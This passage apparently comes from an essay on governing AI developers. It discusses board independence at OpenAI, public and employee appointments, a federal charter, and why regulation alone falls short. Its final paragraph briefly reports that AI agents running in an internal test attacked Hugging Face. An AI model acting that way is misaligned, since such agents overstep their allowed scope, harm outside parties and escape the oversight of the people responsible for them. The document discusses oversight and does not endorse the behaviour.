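Independent directors could still lose to a united staff, and at OpenAI the existing directors would choose them. A few public appointments would address the second problem, because those directors would owe their seats to someone outside the board. Congress set a precedent in 1962 when it provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation and let the president appoint three of its 15 directors. But a government might choose people who wanted to win a race with China, or who would use their seats to reward the government's friends. Having several bodies make the appointments would reduce that risk.

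Letting employees elect some directors would probably make matters worse. Danish law gives employees seats on Novo Nordisk's board, where they may counterbalance the shareholders. But many OpenAI employees are shareholders, so the same rule would strengthen the group that defeated the board in 2023.

Even an excellent board at OpenAI would have limited influence over its competitors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies will bring society little benefit, because other companies will rush to take up any profitable work those companies abandon. They cite Anthropic, which used to pause work on a model it considered dangerous but said in February 2026 that it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

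Regulation that covers every developer addresses this problem directly. If every developer must run the same test before a release, OpenAI loses fewer customers when its directors insist on it. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, also stresses the "enduring importance" of outside regulation of how companies use AI, and treats their internal governance as a separate matter.

Frazier proposed a federal charter for the leading AI developers. A single national authority would review each developer's corporate structure, and Congress could give it enough money to check that developers kept to their missions. He thought state attorneys general lacked the resources and political will for the job, and that different state rules would create uncertainty for companies. California and Delaware did better than he expected at OpenAI, but they had power there because it began as a charity,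 and they don't have that power over a developer that was always an ordinary company. A charter could also require every developer to have independent directors, so that a developer with a cautious board would not be at a disadvantage.

Companies could lobby a national regulator, and Fried and Reiter think governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so quickly. A rule about releases would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in an internal test. People inside the company are best placed to notice that kind of danger, and someone there needs the authority to stop the work before a regulator has heard of it.
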